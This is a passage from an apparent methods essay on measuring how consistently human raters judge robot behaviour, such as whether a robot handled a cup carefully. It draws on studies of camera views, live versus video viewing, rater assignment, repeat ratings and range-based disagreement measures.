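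Answers also depended on which camera came first. Liang and colleagues ran seven evaluators twice on 18 clips with identical input to measure how often their answers changed by chance, then ran them again with a different camera as the main one. Every evaluator's answers matched less often after the swap than in the repeat, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In a study with people, the main view should be the same video that the first group saw, in the same position on the screen. Another group could see the views in a different arrangement, to test whether the layout affects the ratings.

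All these scores measure accuracy against a reference. The benchmark didn't measure whether the evaluators agreed with one another, and it tested no human raters. The 36% figure and the paired views are more likely to apply to human studies than the size of any gain.

### Predicting someone else's rating

One robot study varied the evidence given to people. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023), 60 people wearing headsets followed a robot through a virtual warehouse. The robot sometimes guided them properly, sometimes spun on the spot and sometimes went the wrong way. The simulation paused at intervals, and each person rated from 1 to 5 how competent the robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. The dataset is called SEAN TOGETHER.

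The researchers then took 120 eight-second samples, two from each follower, and recruited 100 online observers to predict the followers' ratings. In one condition, observers saw only an animated reconstruction of the follower's face. In another, they saw a moving map showing the robot, the follower, other pedestrians, obstacles, the destination and the direction of the follower's gaze. In the third, they saw the map, then the face, then both side by side. Ten people judged each sample in each condition.

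| Rating to predict | Exactly right: face | Exactly right: map | Exactly right: both | Average error: face | Average error: map | Average error: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 19% | 40% | 42% | 1.74 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Surprise | 20% | 30% | 32% | 1.53 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Clear intention | 21% | 37% | 41% | 1.64 | 1.19 | 1.07 |

With five possible answers, the observers who saw only the face did about as well as random guessing. The map helped a great deal. Adding the face to the map reduced the error significantly only for clear intention. Observers in this third condition had all the evidence from the other two, but they also saw each display twice, so some of the small improvement could come from the second viewing.

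Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67 for competence, 0.54 for surprise and 0.68 for intention. The map made predictions more accurate, but Zhang and colleagues don't report alpha separately for each condition, so the published results don't show whether it also made observers agree more.

The task also differs from rating a robot because each prediction had a correct answer, the number the follower had given, and observers earned a small bonus for each one they got right. An observer who considers the robot perfectly competent should still predict a 2 if the follower looks lost and annoyed. Two observers with different standards of competence could therefore make the same prediction, and their agreement would not show whether "competent" is clear. The follower's face is also direct evidence of the follower's opinion but only indirect evidence of how well the robot navigated.

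A later study shows how different the two tasks can be. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) showed 80 people top-down videos from the same dataset and asked how competent the follower thought the robot was. In half of the videos, the researchers had replaced the robot's path with one that their model expected to look better, but left the follower's movement unchanged. No follower had experienced those paths, so there was no real opinion to predict. The participants may have given their own view of the robot instead. An experimenter who wants to test a criterion should ask for that view directly, with a question such as "Was the robot competent?"

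### Agreement on what is easy to see

Physiotherapists often judge how a patient walks from video, and their agreement can vary between questions about the same recording. Brunnekreef, van Uden and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of videotaped observational gait analysis in patients with orthopedic impairments*, asked ten raters to judge 30 patients on a 12-item form. Four raters were inexperienced, four were experienced and two were experts who had helped design the form. The videos showed each patient from both sides, the front and the back. Raters could slow down or pause the video and watch it as often as they liked. They rated every patient again at least three weeks later.

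Overall agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.40 for the inexperienced raters, 0.42 for the experienced raters and 0.54 for the experts. But agreement differed greatly between items, as these results for the four experienced raters show.

| Item | Agreement between raters | Repeat consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk leans sideways | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Arm swing is reduced | 0.53 | 0.75 |
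| Knee doesn't straighten fully before the heel lands | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Pelvis rotates back too far | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Ankle doesn't push down enough | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Trunk is ahead of the hips | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Brunnekreef and colleagues attribute the high values to movements that are easy to observe and the low ones to movements that are hard to see. The repeat ratings support this for the pelvis and the ankle, where raters often failed to reproduce even their own answers. But for trunk position, each rater gave much the same answers three weeks later and still disagreed with the others, as they would if each had a settled but different idea of how far forward is too far.

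This comparison is only suggestive, because there were few raters and they seldom marked some of the faults. The experienced group reported excessive pelvic rotation in just 7.9% of cases, which by itself can lower the intraclass correlation. The items also differ in wording, not only in visibility. A robot study should analyse each question separately, because an average over all 12 items would have hidden the contrast between the pelvis and the trunk.

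The gait study also shows how replay can reduce agreement. Some patients limped on one step and walked normally on the next, so raters who froze the video at different steps could give different answers and all be right about what they saw. According to the study, earlier studies without slow motion were not always less reliable. If a robot repeats a movement in one episode, the criterion should specify whether a single fault is enough.

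### A control criterion

If giving raters the force trace doesn't change how much they agree about "carefully", a control criterion helps to show whether they could read the trace. This is a second, precisely worded question about the same episodes, with a known answer that raters can work out only from the trace.

For the force trace, the question could be "Did the gripper force go above 5 newtons at any point?" The experimenter picks episodes so that the answer is yes in half of them and can't be inferred from the video. Raters who have only the video should then be right about half the time. Raters who also have the trace should nearly always be right, and should agree almost completely. If they don't, the trace didn't give them the evidence it was meant to supply, and finding the same level of agreement about "carefully" with and without it reveals very little about the criterion.

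The experimenter should check accuracy as well as agreement. Raters who all assume the robot grips gently will agree on the control question even without the trace, so adding the trace can improve only their accuracy, from 50% to nearly 100%.

Each step needs its own control question. For the extra cameras, the experimenter could put a red or blue sticker on the far side of the cup and ask raters what colour it is. For a condition that adds an image of the starting scene, the experimenter could ask whether the robot turned the knob up or down. It also helps to ask one question that raters can answer in every condition, such as whether the cup reached the table. If agreement on that question falls as raters get more evidence, the extra material is probably making their task harder.

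A question about newtons may also suggest to raters that "carefully" refers to force, so the control question should come after all the carefulness ratings or go to a separate group. Because the question tells raters exactly what to look for, correct answers show only that they can read the trace. When judging carefulness, raters still have to decide for themselves whether to look at it.

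## Adding live presence, and what it changes besides evidence

People may still disagree about "carefully" when they watch the robot in person after reviewing extra camera footage and sensor records. This doesn't prove that the criterion is unclear, because being in the room takes some evidence away and can also change the question people answer.

### What a live rater gains and loses

Suppose someone stands two metres from the robot as it carries the paper cup. They can judge distance with both eyes, step sideways to look behind the gripper, and hear the cup crumple. But they can't replay the grasp or slow it down, and a camera 20 cm from the gripper might have shown a small dent better. They still don't know the gripper force either. Live presence and video can therefore each provide evidence that the other lacks. If people agree no more often after watching live, that may be only because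 the gains and losses in evidence cancel out.

Live raters also have less evidence in common. Everyone who watches a recording sees the same footage, but three people around a table see different sides of a cup, and each chooses where to look. If only one of them sees a dent in the cup, they may disagree because the other two are missing evidence, even though the three together see everything.

Live raters also usually judge from memory. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers tend to survey people after an encounter with a robot, because interruptions can affect what happens. They could freeze their own virtual-reality simulation while a person gave a rating, which isn't possible in a live encounter.

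### Bystanders and participants

A *bystander* watches the robot deal with an object or with someone else. A *participant* is the person the robot is dealing with, such as someone who takes the cup from its gripper.

Participants can get evidence that nobody else has, by feeling how firmly the robot holds on to the cup or reaching for it early to see whether the robot responds. They may also interpret the criterion differently, reading "Was the robot careful?" as "Was the robot careful with me?" Two participants who answer mainly from their own comfort can give different answers and both be right, because each is reporting a different fact.

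Some people fall between the two roles. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) describes its participants as "included observers", who were present but took no initiative in the interactions. Bystanders aren't always detached either. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025), a study of how people in public places describe a robot's conduct, found that bystanders' descriptions contributed to what the group was doing and were not neutral summaries. An experimenter therefore shouldn't treat a bystander's remark to a friend as a rating.

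Taking part can change ratings even when the robot is somewhere else. In *Investigating Human Perceptions of Robot Capabilities in Remote Human-Robot Team Tasks* (Canning, Donahue and Scheutz, 2014), 183 online workers watched video from a robot's camera while another person directed the robot in a search for a strong signal. The workers then thought they were directing the robot themselves, but they were watching a recording and the steering buttons did nothing.

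On a nine-point scale, the robot's average score for being helpful and capable fell from 6.84 when people observed to 4.50 when they took part. Ratings also varied more, with the standard deviation rising from 1.72 to 2.37. But when people took part, the robot ignored their commands, and how often it seemed to obey depended on luck. The wider spread may just mean that some people had a more frustrating robot than others.

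### When "agreement" means similar results

Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire compared live and video ratings in two trials in 2006. In the pilot, reported in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006), 15 people each sat in a chair while a robot brought them a television remote from the front, the left or the right. Each person also watched videos of the same approaches with an actor in the chair. About half did the live session first.

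The paper reports how often the same person gave the same answer live and on video: 87% of the time on whether the robot's speed was right, 85% on the least-liked direction, about 58% on the favourite direction, and 60% to 80% on stopping distance. These figures don't measure agreement between people, but for three of the questions the paper gives enough detail to work out how often two people chosen at random would have given the same answer.

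| Question | Same person, live and video | Two people, both live | Two people, both on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite direction (14 people) | 57% | 40% | 40% |
| Least-liked direction (13 people) | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Speed (15 people) | 87% | 49% | 40% |

On speed, 13 of the 15 people gave the same answer live and on video, but they often disagreed with each other. In the live session, nine thought the speed about right and six thought it too slow, so two people chosen at random would have agreed 49% of the time. On video, seven thought it about right, seven too slow and one too fast, which lowers that figure to 40%. The drop comes from two people changing their answers, so it is weak evidence about the effect of video.

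Answers about the favourite direction show the opposite problem. In both sessions, seven people chose the right, six the left and one the front, but six of the 14 changed their answer between sessions. Woods and colleagues attribute the changes to weak preferences between left and right. They also repeated every approach to check consistency. The results could have shown whether people changed their answers just as often when the medium stayed the same, but the paper doesn't report them.

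How people sat also affected the live episodes. The robot stopped half a metre from the nearest part of the body, give or take 15 cm. If someone stretched out their legs, it stopped that far from their feet, and they couldn't reach the remote control. Those who rated the distance from the front as too far usually had their legs stretched out. The video viewers all judged the distance from an actor's seat. So a difference between someone's live and video answers could reflect a real difference in where the robot stopped.

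The main trial had 42 people and covered sitting at a table, sitting in the open, standing in the open and standing against a wall. Walters, Lohse and colleagues later reported in *Evaluating the Behaviour of Domestic Robots Using Video-Based Studies* that the live and video results agreed closely. In both, for example, people who were sitting down disliked a direct approach from the front. But people seated at the table rated approaches from the front as more efficient than approaches from behind when they watched the video, and showed no significant preference live.

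According to both papers, video is likely to become less suitable as interaction increases. Woods and colleagues cite research showing that babies happily interact with their mothers over live video but become distressed by a recording, in which the mother doesn't respond to them. Video is a better substitute for live presence when a robot follows a fixed path to a chair than when it has to time a handover to a person's reach.

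### Shifted averages and changed agreement

Most comparisons of live and recorded robots report average ratings, which don't measure agreement by themselves. Suppose four people watch a robot on video and all rate its carefulness 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If four live bystanders all give it a 4, the average is lower but the bystanders still agree perfectly. If they instead give it 3, 4, 6 and 7, the average is still 5 but they disagree widely.

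When a group rates the same episode, the standard deviation shows how much its members differ. *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021) reports standard deviations for such ratings. The researchers randomly assigned 120 people to watch a child-sized humanoid robot talk with an actor for about four and a half minutes, either live, through a virtual-reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary 2D screen, and analysed the ratings of 119. Everyone was a bystander, the script was always the same, and the cameras stood where a live viewer would have sat, so the study isolates the effect of presence much better than comparing a live seat with an arbitrary camera angle would.

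| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Live | Virtual reality | 3D video | 2D video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediacy: average | 4.88 | 4.48 | 3.86 | 3.43 |
| Immediacy: standard deviation | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Human likeness: average | 3.53 | 2.91 | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| Human likeness: standard deviation | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Immediacy, which covered feelings such as being in the middle of the scene or having the robot within one's grasp, was significantly higher live than on either screen. But the live group's rating of how human the robot seemed differed significantly only from the virtual-reality group's. The groups didn't differ significantly in how eerie or likeable they found the robot, or in whether they would buy one. Mara and colleagues warn that their study was large enough to detect only medium or large effects.

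The spread in human-likeness ratings was almost the same live (standard deviation 0.93) and on 2D video (1.00), so there is no sign that being in the room changed how far people differed. But the comparison is weak, because with about 30 people in each group, one standard deviation would have to be roughly 45% larger than the other for the difference to be significant on a standard test. The actor and a hidden operator performed the scene afresh for live viewers, while everyone else saw a recording of one performance. Small differences between performances could have widened the live spread.

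Mara and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can compare the spreads for the other ratings too. But everyone rated the same scene, so the data can't be used to calculate an intraclass correlation, which requires ratings of several episodes.

Statistical significance doesn't measure agreement either. In Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, ten people compared ways for a robot arm to move a game piece, live and on video. In the live session, a longer pause before lifting the piece made the robot seem significantly more intelligent, and a faster withdrawal made it seem more alive. Neither effect was significant on video. Tashiro et al. conclude that people interpret live movements "more strongly and consistently".

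A difference between two movements can become significant because the average difference grows or because the difference varies less from person to person. Only the second would mean that people agreed more about the movement's effect. The significance tests don't distinguish the two, and the paper reports no measure of agreement that would.

### Taking part and watching someone else take part

Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison of participants with viewers in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*. They divided 160 people into four equal groups. One group met a wheeled robot in a real laboratory, and another steered an avatar around a simulated copy of the room. The other two groups watched recordings of these sessions. A camera on the participant's chest recorded each session in the real laboratory, so the viewer saw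 the robot from roughly the participant's position.

Each session had two tasks. In one, the participant followed the robot along a path. In the other, the robot led them to four pictures, asked them to count objects in each, moved away while they counted, and came back.

People who watched recordings of the following task in the real laboratory rated the robot as more competent than participants there did, at 5.05 against 4.65 on a seven-point scale. In the picture task, participants rated it higher than viewers did, at 5.56 against 5.20 across the real and simulated rooms. An experimenter therefore can't predict participants' ratings by adjusting video ratings by a fixed amount.

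These differences may not come from participation alone. Tsoi and colleagues recruited the people who met the real robot through flyers and word of mouth, and everyone else online. The videos also had captions and no sound. People who watched videos of the real sessions reported more effort than the participants did, at 3.05 against 1.98 on a seven-point scale.

The paper gives no figure for agreement, and one would be hard to calculate even from the individual ratings. Tsoi and colleagues paired each viewer with one participant's session, so a typical session has one rating from the participant and one from a viewer, with no second viewer to compare. The ratings could show how closely participants and their viewers matched across 40 real sessions, but not whether viewers agreed more with each other than participants did. If several people had watched each recording, the study could at least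 have measured agreement among viewers.

### How position changes the question

In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a virtual-reality headset to show 24 people a robot moving between two groups of pedestrians. Each participant rated the same three behaviours from above, from the position of the nearest pedestrian in a group (0.95 m from the robot at its closest), and from that of the farthest (2.53 m). The behaviours were a path from a conventional planning program, a path from a program trained in simulation, and the second path with an added nod of the robot's head.

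Agrawal and colleagues showed people the robot in virtual reality, so this was not live presence. They chose virtual reality partly to keep the sound and physical risk of a real robot from obscuring the effect of position. The table shows how disturbing people found the robot on a seven-point scale, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Behaviour | From above | Far pedestrian | Near pedestrian |
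|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional path | 2.39 (1.14) | 2.29 (1.21) | 2.80 (1.36) |
| Learned path | 2.31 (1.25) | 1.92 (0.82) | 2.51 (1.35) |
| Learned path with nod | 2.07 (1.11) | 2.47 (1.65) | 2.91 (1.68) |

Overall, people found the robot significantly more disturbing from the near position than from either of the others. For all three behaviours, their ratings also varied more from the near position than from above. This doesn't establish that closeness reduces agreement, because most ratings were near the bottom of the scale. There is little room to differ there, so the spread tends to grow as the average rises. In the nodding condition, the robot also nodded at the person whose viewpoint it was, so the gesture differed slightly between positions.

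The paper doesn't report agreement across the different paths, which would require each person's ratings. It does report that scores on a questionnaire about negative attitudes towards interacting with robots explained 39% of the variance in how sociable people found the robot, but almost none of the variance in how disturbing they found it. Better evidence about the robot's path may not remove a difference that comes from a rater's general unease about robots.

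Someone looking down on the scene and someone less than a metre from the robot may disagree about how disturbing it is and both be right, because each judges it from their own position. The criterion needs to specify whose experience counts, even when raters watch ordinary video. In *Shaping Perceptions of Robots With Video Vantages*, Chan, Hauser and Modak (2025) found that an observer's view consistently produced higher ratings of the robot's social intelligence than the view of the person meeting the robot. The answer to "Did the robot keep at least a metre from everyone?" depends much less on the rater's position, although some positions make the distance easier to judge.

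### Designing a live comparison

None of these robot studies reports how well live raters agreed with each other, or how well video raters did, across a set of episodes. A study of surgical skill has compared physical and video rating. A robot study could compare agreement within the two groups by collecting several kinds of rating for each episode. Suppose the robot now hands the paper cup to a person while bystanders watch from marked places.

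| Group | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | After taking the cup | After watching the recording |
| Bystanders | After watching from marked places | After watching the recording |
| Video viewers | After watching the recording | After watching it again |

The recording should come from a camera at one of the bystanders' places, at eye height and with sound. Bystanders and video viewers then judge the same handover from a similar angle, so a difference between them is less likely to come from the camera position. Comparing bystanders in different places shows how much the angle matters. The control question about a coloured sticker on the far side of the cup also helps, because anyone who can't name the colour probably couldn't see a dent there either.

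Most handovers have only one participant, so the experimenter has to compare participants' ratings with bystanders' ratings over many episodes. If participants always rate the robot one point lower than bystanders do but rank the episodes in the same order, they are probably applying a stricter standard. If they rank the episodes differently, they may have felt something the bystanders couldn't see or be judging something else.

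To tell these explanations apart, it can help to ask everyone "Did the robot handle the cup carefully?" and to ask the people in the room "Did you feel comfortable?" as well. If participants' answers about care closely follow their own comfort while the bystanders' answers don't, the participants have probably answered a different question. Video viewers can say only how comfortable they think they would have been.

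Live presence and video each provide some evidence the other doesn't, so the bystanders later watch the recording too. They then have everything the video viewers had, plus whatever they remember from the room. If bystanders agree more after the replay, some of them probably missed something the first time. But a second look may change ratings even without new evidence, so the video viewers also watch twice. The experimenter should keep the bystanders' first ratings, because the second ones no longer reflect live presence alone.

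*More than Chit-Chat* (2024), a study of robots that make small talk, is a small precedent for rating the same encounters in person and on video. The researchers randomly chose five people who had talked with the robot and showed their recorded sessions to online raters. They then averaged each online rater's scores across the five pairs of videos. To study agreement, they would have needed to keep the scores for each conversation separate.

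A recording also fixes what the participant does. In *VID2REAL HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues filmed a four-legged robot waiting at a door, from the viewpoint of a person who then opened it. They asked 385 online viewers whether they would have responded as the person in the video did. On a five-point scale, the average answer was 3.37 when the robot waited silently and 4.28 when it asked for help. A live participant might have walked past the silent robot, producing a different episode. Hauser and colleagues also ran a live version with 26 people and report that it confirmed the online findings, but similar findings from the two methods don't show that raters agreed with one another.

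## Assigning raters and recording their answers

People disagree more about some episodes than about others. If one group judges 50 easy episodes from video and another judges 50 difficult ones with force traces, a difference in agreement may come from the episodes rather than the evidence, so every group should judge the same episodes. Chen and Zhang used the same items for every group in their tests of added context and new guidelines for rating word pairs and online comments.

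### How many raters

Two raters per episode are too few to show which episodes divide people. Suppose 60% of potential raters would call an episode careful and 40% would not. Two raters chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Five raters will all agree 9% of the time, and eight will all agree 2% of the time.

Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BOT-Scale*, had eight people score 800 videos of simulated robots from 1 to 5, which produced 6,400 ratings. Single raters' scores correlated at 0.821. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the correlation *r* between single ones:

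reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This gives 0.973 for eight raters and 0.976 for nine, so a ninth would have added only 0.003. But these figures are for average scores over the whole set of videos. A study of disagreement must also measure how people split on particular episodes, and eight raters are too few to do that well. If 60% of people would answer "careful", a panel of eight has a 41% chance of a tie or a majority for "not careful".

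Ideally every rater in a group judges every episode, so that the experimenter can tell a strict rater from a bad episode. When that is too much work, the experimenter can spread the episodes evenly among the raters. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, needed doctors' answers to questions about cancer patients to test an AI system. A pair drawn from four oncologists reviewed each patient's records, and the researchers assigned patients at random while making sure that no pair got many more patients than the others.

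Raters should also work alone. The oncologists couldn't see each other's answers or anything the AI system had written. Similarly, when annotators reviewed 8,677 episodes on which *PROVE* and a simulator's built-in checks disagreed, they didn't know either verdict.

### Separate groups or the same raters

A rater who has seen the force trace for an episode can't go back to judging the video as if the force were unknown. Using a separate group for each evidence condition avoids this problem, which is called carry-over. Chen and Zhang, for example, blocked workers from joining more than one condition of the same task. But separate groups need more people and may differ by chance. If most raters in the video group ignore force and most in the force group care about it, the experimenter will be comparing two readings of "carefully" as well as two kinds of evidence. Random assignment makes a large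 imbalance unlikely only if the groups are fairly big.

Using the same raters throughout removes that problem, since the experimenter compares each person with themselves. But the raters have to see the front video first, then the other cameras, then the sensor records. Having half of them go through the conditions in reverse, a common way to deal with order effects, doesn't work here because they would start with all the evidence.

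Carry-over also happens between episodes. If raters see each episode's force trace right after judging its video, by the twentieth episode they may have learned that this gripper often squeezes hard when it looks gentle, and they will judge the remaining videos with that in mind. Raters should therefore finish the video-only ratings of all episodes before they see any traces.

Even then, people may stick to their first verdict to look consistent, or change it just because someone asked again. Randomly assigning people to three groups can help separate these effects from the effect of the force trace.

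| Group | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | Front video | Front video again |
| Reveal | Front video | Front video and force trace |
| Trace from the start | Front video and force trace | The same again |

Suppose agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.66 in the video-only group and from 0.60 to 0.80 in the reveal group. A second look then accounts for about 0.06 of the reveal group's rise, and the trace for the other 0.14. Comparing the first ratings of the video-only group and the group with the trace from the start provides a check on the trace's effect, because nobody in either group has given an earlier verdict. By their second ratings, the reveal group and the group with the trace from the start have seen the same evidence and looked twice. If those ratings differ, the reveal group's first verdicts, given without the trace, probably influenced its second ones.

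### Rating again without new evidence

Rating the same items a second time can appear to raise agreement considerably. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three people rate 1,000 texts on a scale from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of the raters rescored 250 of the texts. Of these, 220 had been chosen because one person's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, and the other 30 had small or moderate differences. The two raters received no new evidence and didn't remember their earlier scores, but the correlation between them on these texts rose from at most 0.24 to 0.68.

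If the raters had received extra context the second time, the context would have looked very effective. Agreement more likely rose because of how the researchers chose the texts. Across all 1,000 texts, the same two raters' original scores had correlated at 0.63, so the second round mostly brought them back to their usual level. Texts chosen for extreme disagreement include many that somebody happened to score unusually, and unusual scores tend not to recur.

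*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), which didn't select texts for disagreement, found almost no change in agreement. In the study, 25 people each labelled the persuasion techniques in 30 dialogues, then in another 174 or 175, and then in the first 30 again. Krippendorff's alpha for those 30 was 0.319 the first time and 0.327 the second, which was not a significant difference.

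The annotators had still changed in other ways. They averaged 5.9 minutes per text, down from 6.6. Experts found slightly more techniques per text (2.29, up from 2.06), while non-experts found slightly fewer (2.51, down from 2.68). A question-and-answer session after the first round may explain some of this. A robot study should avoid such a session between ratings, or give the same one to every group.

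### Hidden repeats

Measuring repeat consistency requires showing raters some episodes twice under the same evidence condition, without telling them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI-written responses were. Some pairs appeared again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. The study also included catch items, in which the two responses were identical, to check that people were paying attention.

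A single robot video has no order to reverse, so the experimenter has to rely on a long gap filled with other episodes. Raters also shouldn't be able to look up their old answers. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about persuasion aimed at teenagers, removed annotators' access to their earlier work before showing them the same 30 texts again. People may still recognise a distinctive episode, but that doesn't always mean they remember their answer. Gailit and colleagues' raters recognised a news story about a house fire without remembering how they had scored it.

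Twenty repeats per rater give only a rough estimate of that rater's consistency. If the true figure is 90%, the standard error is about seven percentage points. Pooling ten raters reduces it to roughly two points, or somewhat more if the raters all find the same episodes difficult. The repeats should include borderline episodes, since almost anyone will give the same answer twice when the cup falls on the floor. They should also come before the rater sees any new evidence, so that they can later help explain a plateau.

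The catch items for a robot study can be episodes with an obvious answer, such as one in which the robot crushes the cup flat.

### Choosing borderline episodes

Benchmark designers often remove the episodes that a study of disagreement needs most. *H2R-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated robot videos, excludes source clips if a blocked view or an ambiguous object state makes the goal or the required contact impossible to judge reliably. This is sensible for scoring AI models against a fixed answer, but raters will probably agree on most of the remaining clips whatever evidence they are shown, so extra evidence could do little to increase agreement.

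A study needs two kinds of borderline episode. In some, the video doesn't show a decisive fact, such as how hard the gripper squeezed. In others, everyone can see what happened, but the result is near a possible threshold, such as a shallow dent in the cup. A few episodes should combine both problems. A good number should be clear successes and clear failures, to check whether new evidence makes people change answers they had no reason to change.

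Given Gailit and colleagues' result, the experimenter should not choose borderline episodes from the same ratings that later serve as the "before" measurement. The experimenter can instead use a separate pilot group or physical measurements, such as a peak force near the value at which the cup starts to dent. Automatic judges may also help, since *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* reports that its automatic verifiers often disagreed with its human annotators about the same videos that divided the annotators, including some in which it was unclear how dark a room must be for the lights to count as off.

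A sample with many borderline episodes will produce lower agreement than a sample of the robot's everyday behaviour. The experimenter should record how many episodes of each kind were available and how many the study used, so that readers don't mistake the result for an estimate of agreement about everyday behaviour.

Each rater should get the episodes in a different random order, because earlier episodes may affect how they score later ones. One of the Estonian raters suspected that a run of subjective texts had led them to look for signs of objectivity and score the next texts lower. Similarly, a run of rough handling could make an average episode look careful.

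### "Cannot tell from this"

A rater who has to answer yes or no will guess when the video doesn't show enough, and the guess looks the same as a firm opinion. An extra option solves this only if it is worded precisely. Markiewicz and colleagues let annotators answer "hard to determine", which could mean that the text gave too little information or that the question was unclear. Raters can report these two causes separately if they are offered both "I cannot tell from this recording" for missing evidence and "I can see what happened, but the question could be taken either way" for an unclear criterion.

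Raters who choose either option should still give their best guess. Suppose a video hides the gripper force in 40 of 100 episodes, and two raters who read the criterion alike would guess at random on those 40. If both must answer, they agree on all of the other 60 and on about 20 of the 40, so agreement is about 0.80. If they both choose "cannot tell" and the experimenter drops those episodes, agreement on the rest is 1.0. A force trace would then seem to add nothing, although it would settle all 40 dropped episodes.

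Moll and colleagues gave their oncologists a box to tick when the records didn't clearly support an answer. Both doctors ticked it for 29 of the 500 questions, and the researchers excluded those without further review. That was reasonable because they needed correct answers to compare with an AI system, but in a study of missing evidence, those 29 would be among the most useful cases.

A general confidence rating is a poor substitute. The Estonian raters marked each score as "not at all", "partially" or "entirely" certain, and their confidence had almost no relation to how much they disagreed (correlation −0.09, not significant). People can be entirely sure of their answers and still disagree if they read the criterion differently.

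### Which answers would be acceptable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare two ways of asking for a rating. In a forced choice the rater picks one option, and in a response set the rater picks every option they think is reasonable. Suppose ten raters of the paper cup split six to four in a forced choice. Six may accept only "yes" and four only "no", or all ten may think both answers are reasonable and six happened to pick "yes". The forced-choice result is the same in both cases, but the response sets would differ.

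Guerdan and colleagues treat the recorded answers as the product of three things: how raters really interpret the item, their errors, and the way they choose when several options seem reasonable. They write this as

**O** = **F**(**Eθ**)

where **θ** is the share of raters who would consistently endorse each response set, **E** describes how often errors change the set they report, **F** describes how they pick one option from that set, and **O** is the resulting share of forced choices. The model assumes that **E** and **F** are the same for all raters. Without response sets, an experimenter who knows only **O** has to guess **F** to work back to **θ**.

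A range is the equivalent of a response set on a numerical scale. Chen and Zhang's workflow, Judgment Sieve, uses range ratings. Workers moved a slider to the lowest acceptable position for an item and then to the highest, comparing the item with five examples already placed along the scale. In a robot study, the examples would be short clips of more and less careful handling. These clips partly define the criterion, so they must be the same in every evidence condition.

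If the full scale has length 1 and rater *i* gives the range from *lᵢ* to *uᵢ*, the ambiguity of an item is the average width:

ambiguity = average of (*uᵢ* − *lᵢ*)

To measure disagreement, Chen and Zhang first calculate how much of one rater's range lies inside another's:

overlap of *i* with *j* = (length shared by the two ranges) / (*uᵢ* − *lᵢ*)

Wide ranges overlap easily by chance. If rater *j*'s range were placed at random, it would be expected to cover a share of *i*'s range equal to its own width, *uⱼ* − *lⱼ*. The formula therefore subtracts that width, adds up the result over all the other raters, averages over *i* and reverses the sign:

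disagreement = −average over *i* of Σ [overlap of *i* with *j* − (*uⱼ* − *lⱼ*)], summed over all *j* other than *i*

A positive result means the ranges overlap less than chance would predict. Suppose A rates the robot's care between 0.2 and 0.6, and B rates it between 0.5 and 0.7. The ambiguity is the average width of the ranges, (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. The ranges overlap by 0.1, which is 0.25 of A's range and 0.5 of B's. Subtracting the width of the other person's range leaves 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 for A and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for B. The disagreement is the negative of the average of these two numbers, −0.075, so A and B agree slightly more than chance would predict.

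| A's range | B's range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row shows that the formula can miss strong disagreement. A and B are almost certain of answers at opposite ends of the scale, yet their disagreement score is close to zero, because two very narrow ranges would seldom overlap by chance anyway. A robot study that uses the formula should therefore also report the distance between the ranges' midpoints. The formula sums over the other raters, so scores are comparable only between episodes with the same number of raters.

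### What Judgment Sieve found

In Chen and Zhang's tests of word similarity and comment toxicity, each worker rated ten items, so about five people in each condition judged each item.

The guidelines came from 40 other people, who rated items and then discussed them online in groups of two or three. Each group had to propose a guideline that would prevent similar disagreements. After removing duplicates, the researchers added six guidelines to the word task and five to the comment task. One was that antonyms are similar, and another was that condescending statements are likely to be toxic.

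Chen and Zhang reported reductions of 11% to 26% for the most ambiguous or most disputed tenth of items, which they had chosen using the baseline ratings. No new group rated those items without a change, so some of each reduction may be the effect that Gailit and colleagues saw. A second baseline group would have shown how much.

When every item had context, average disagreement rose by 2.06% for words and 3.54% for comments. Neither rise was significant at the study's threshold of 0.01, though the rise for comments was fairly close (p = 0.026). Chen and Zhang suggest that context may have made a comment's setting clearer while bringing out different ideas of what toxicity means. Similarly, a force trace could make it clearer what a robot did while bringing out different ideas of what "carefully" means.

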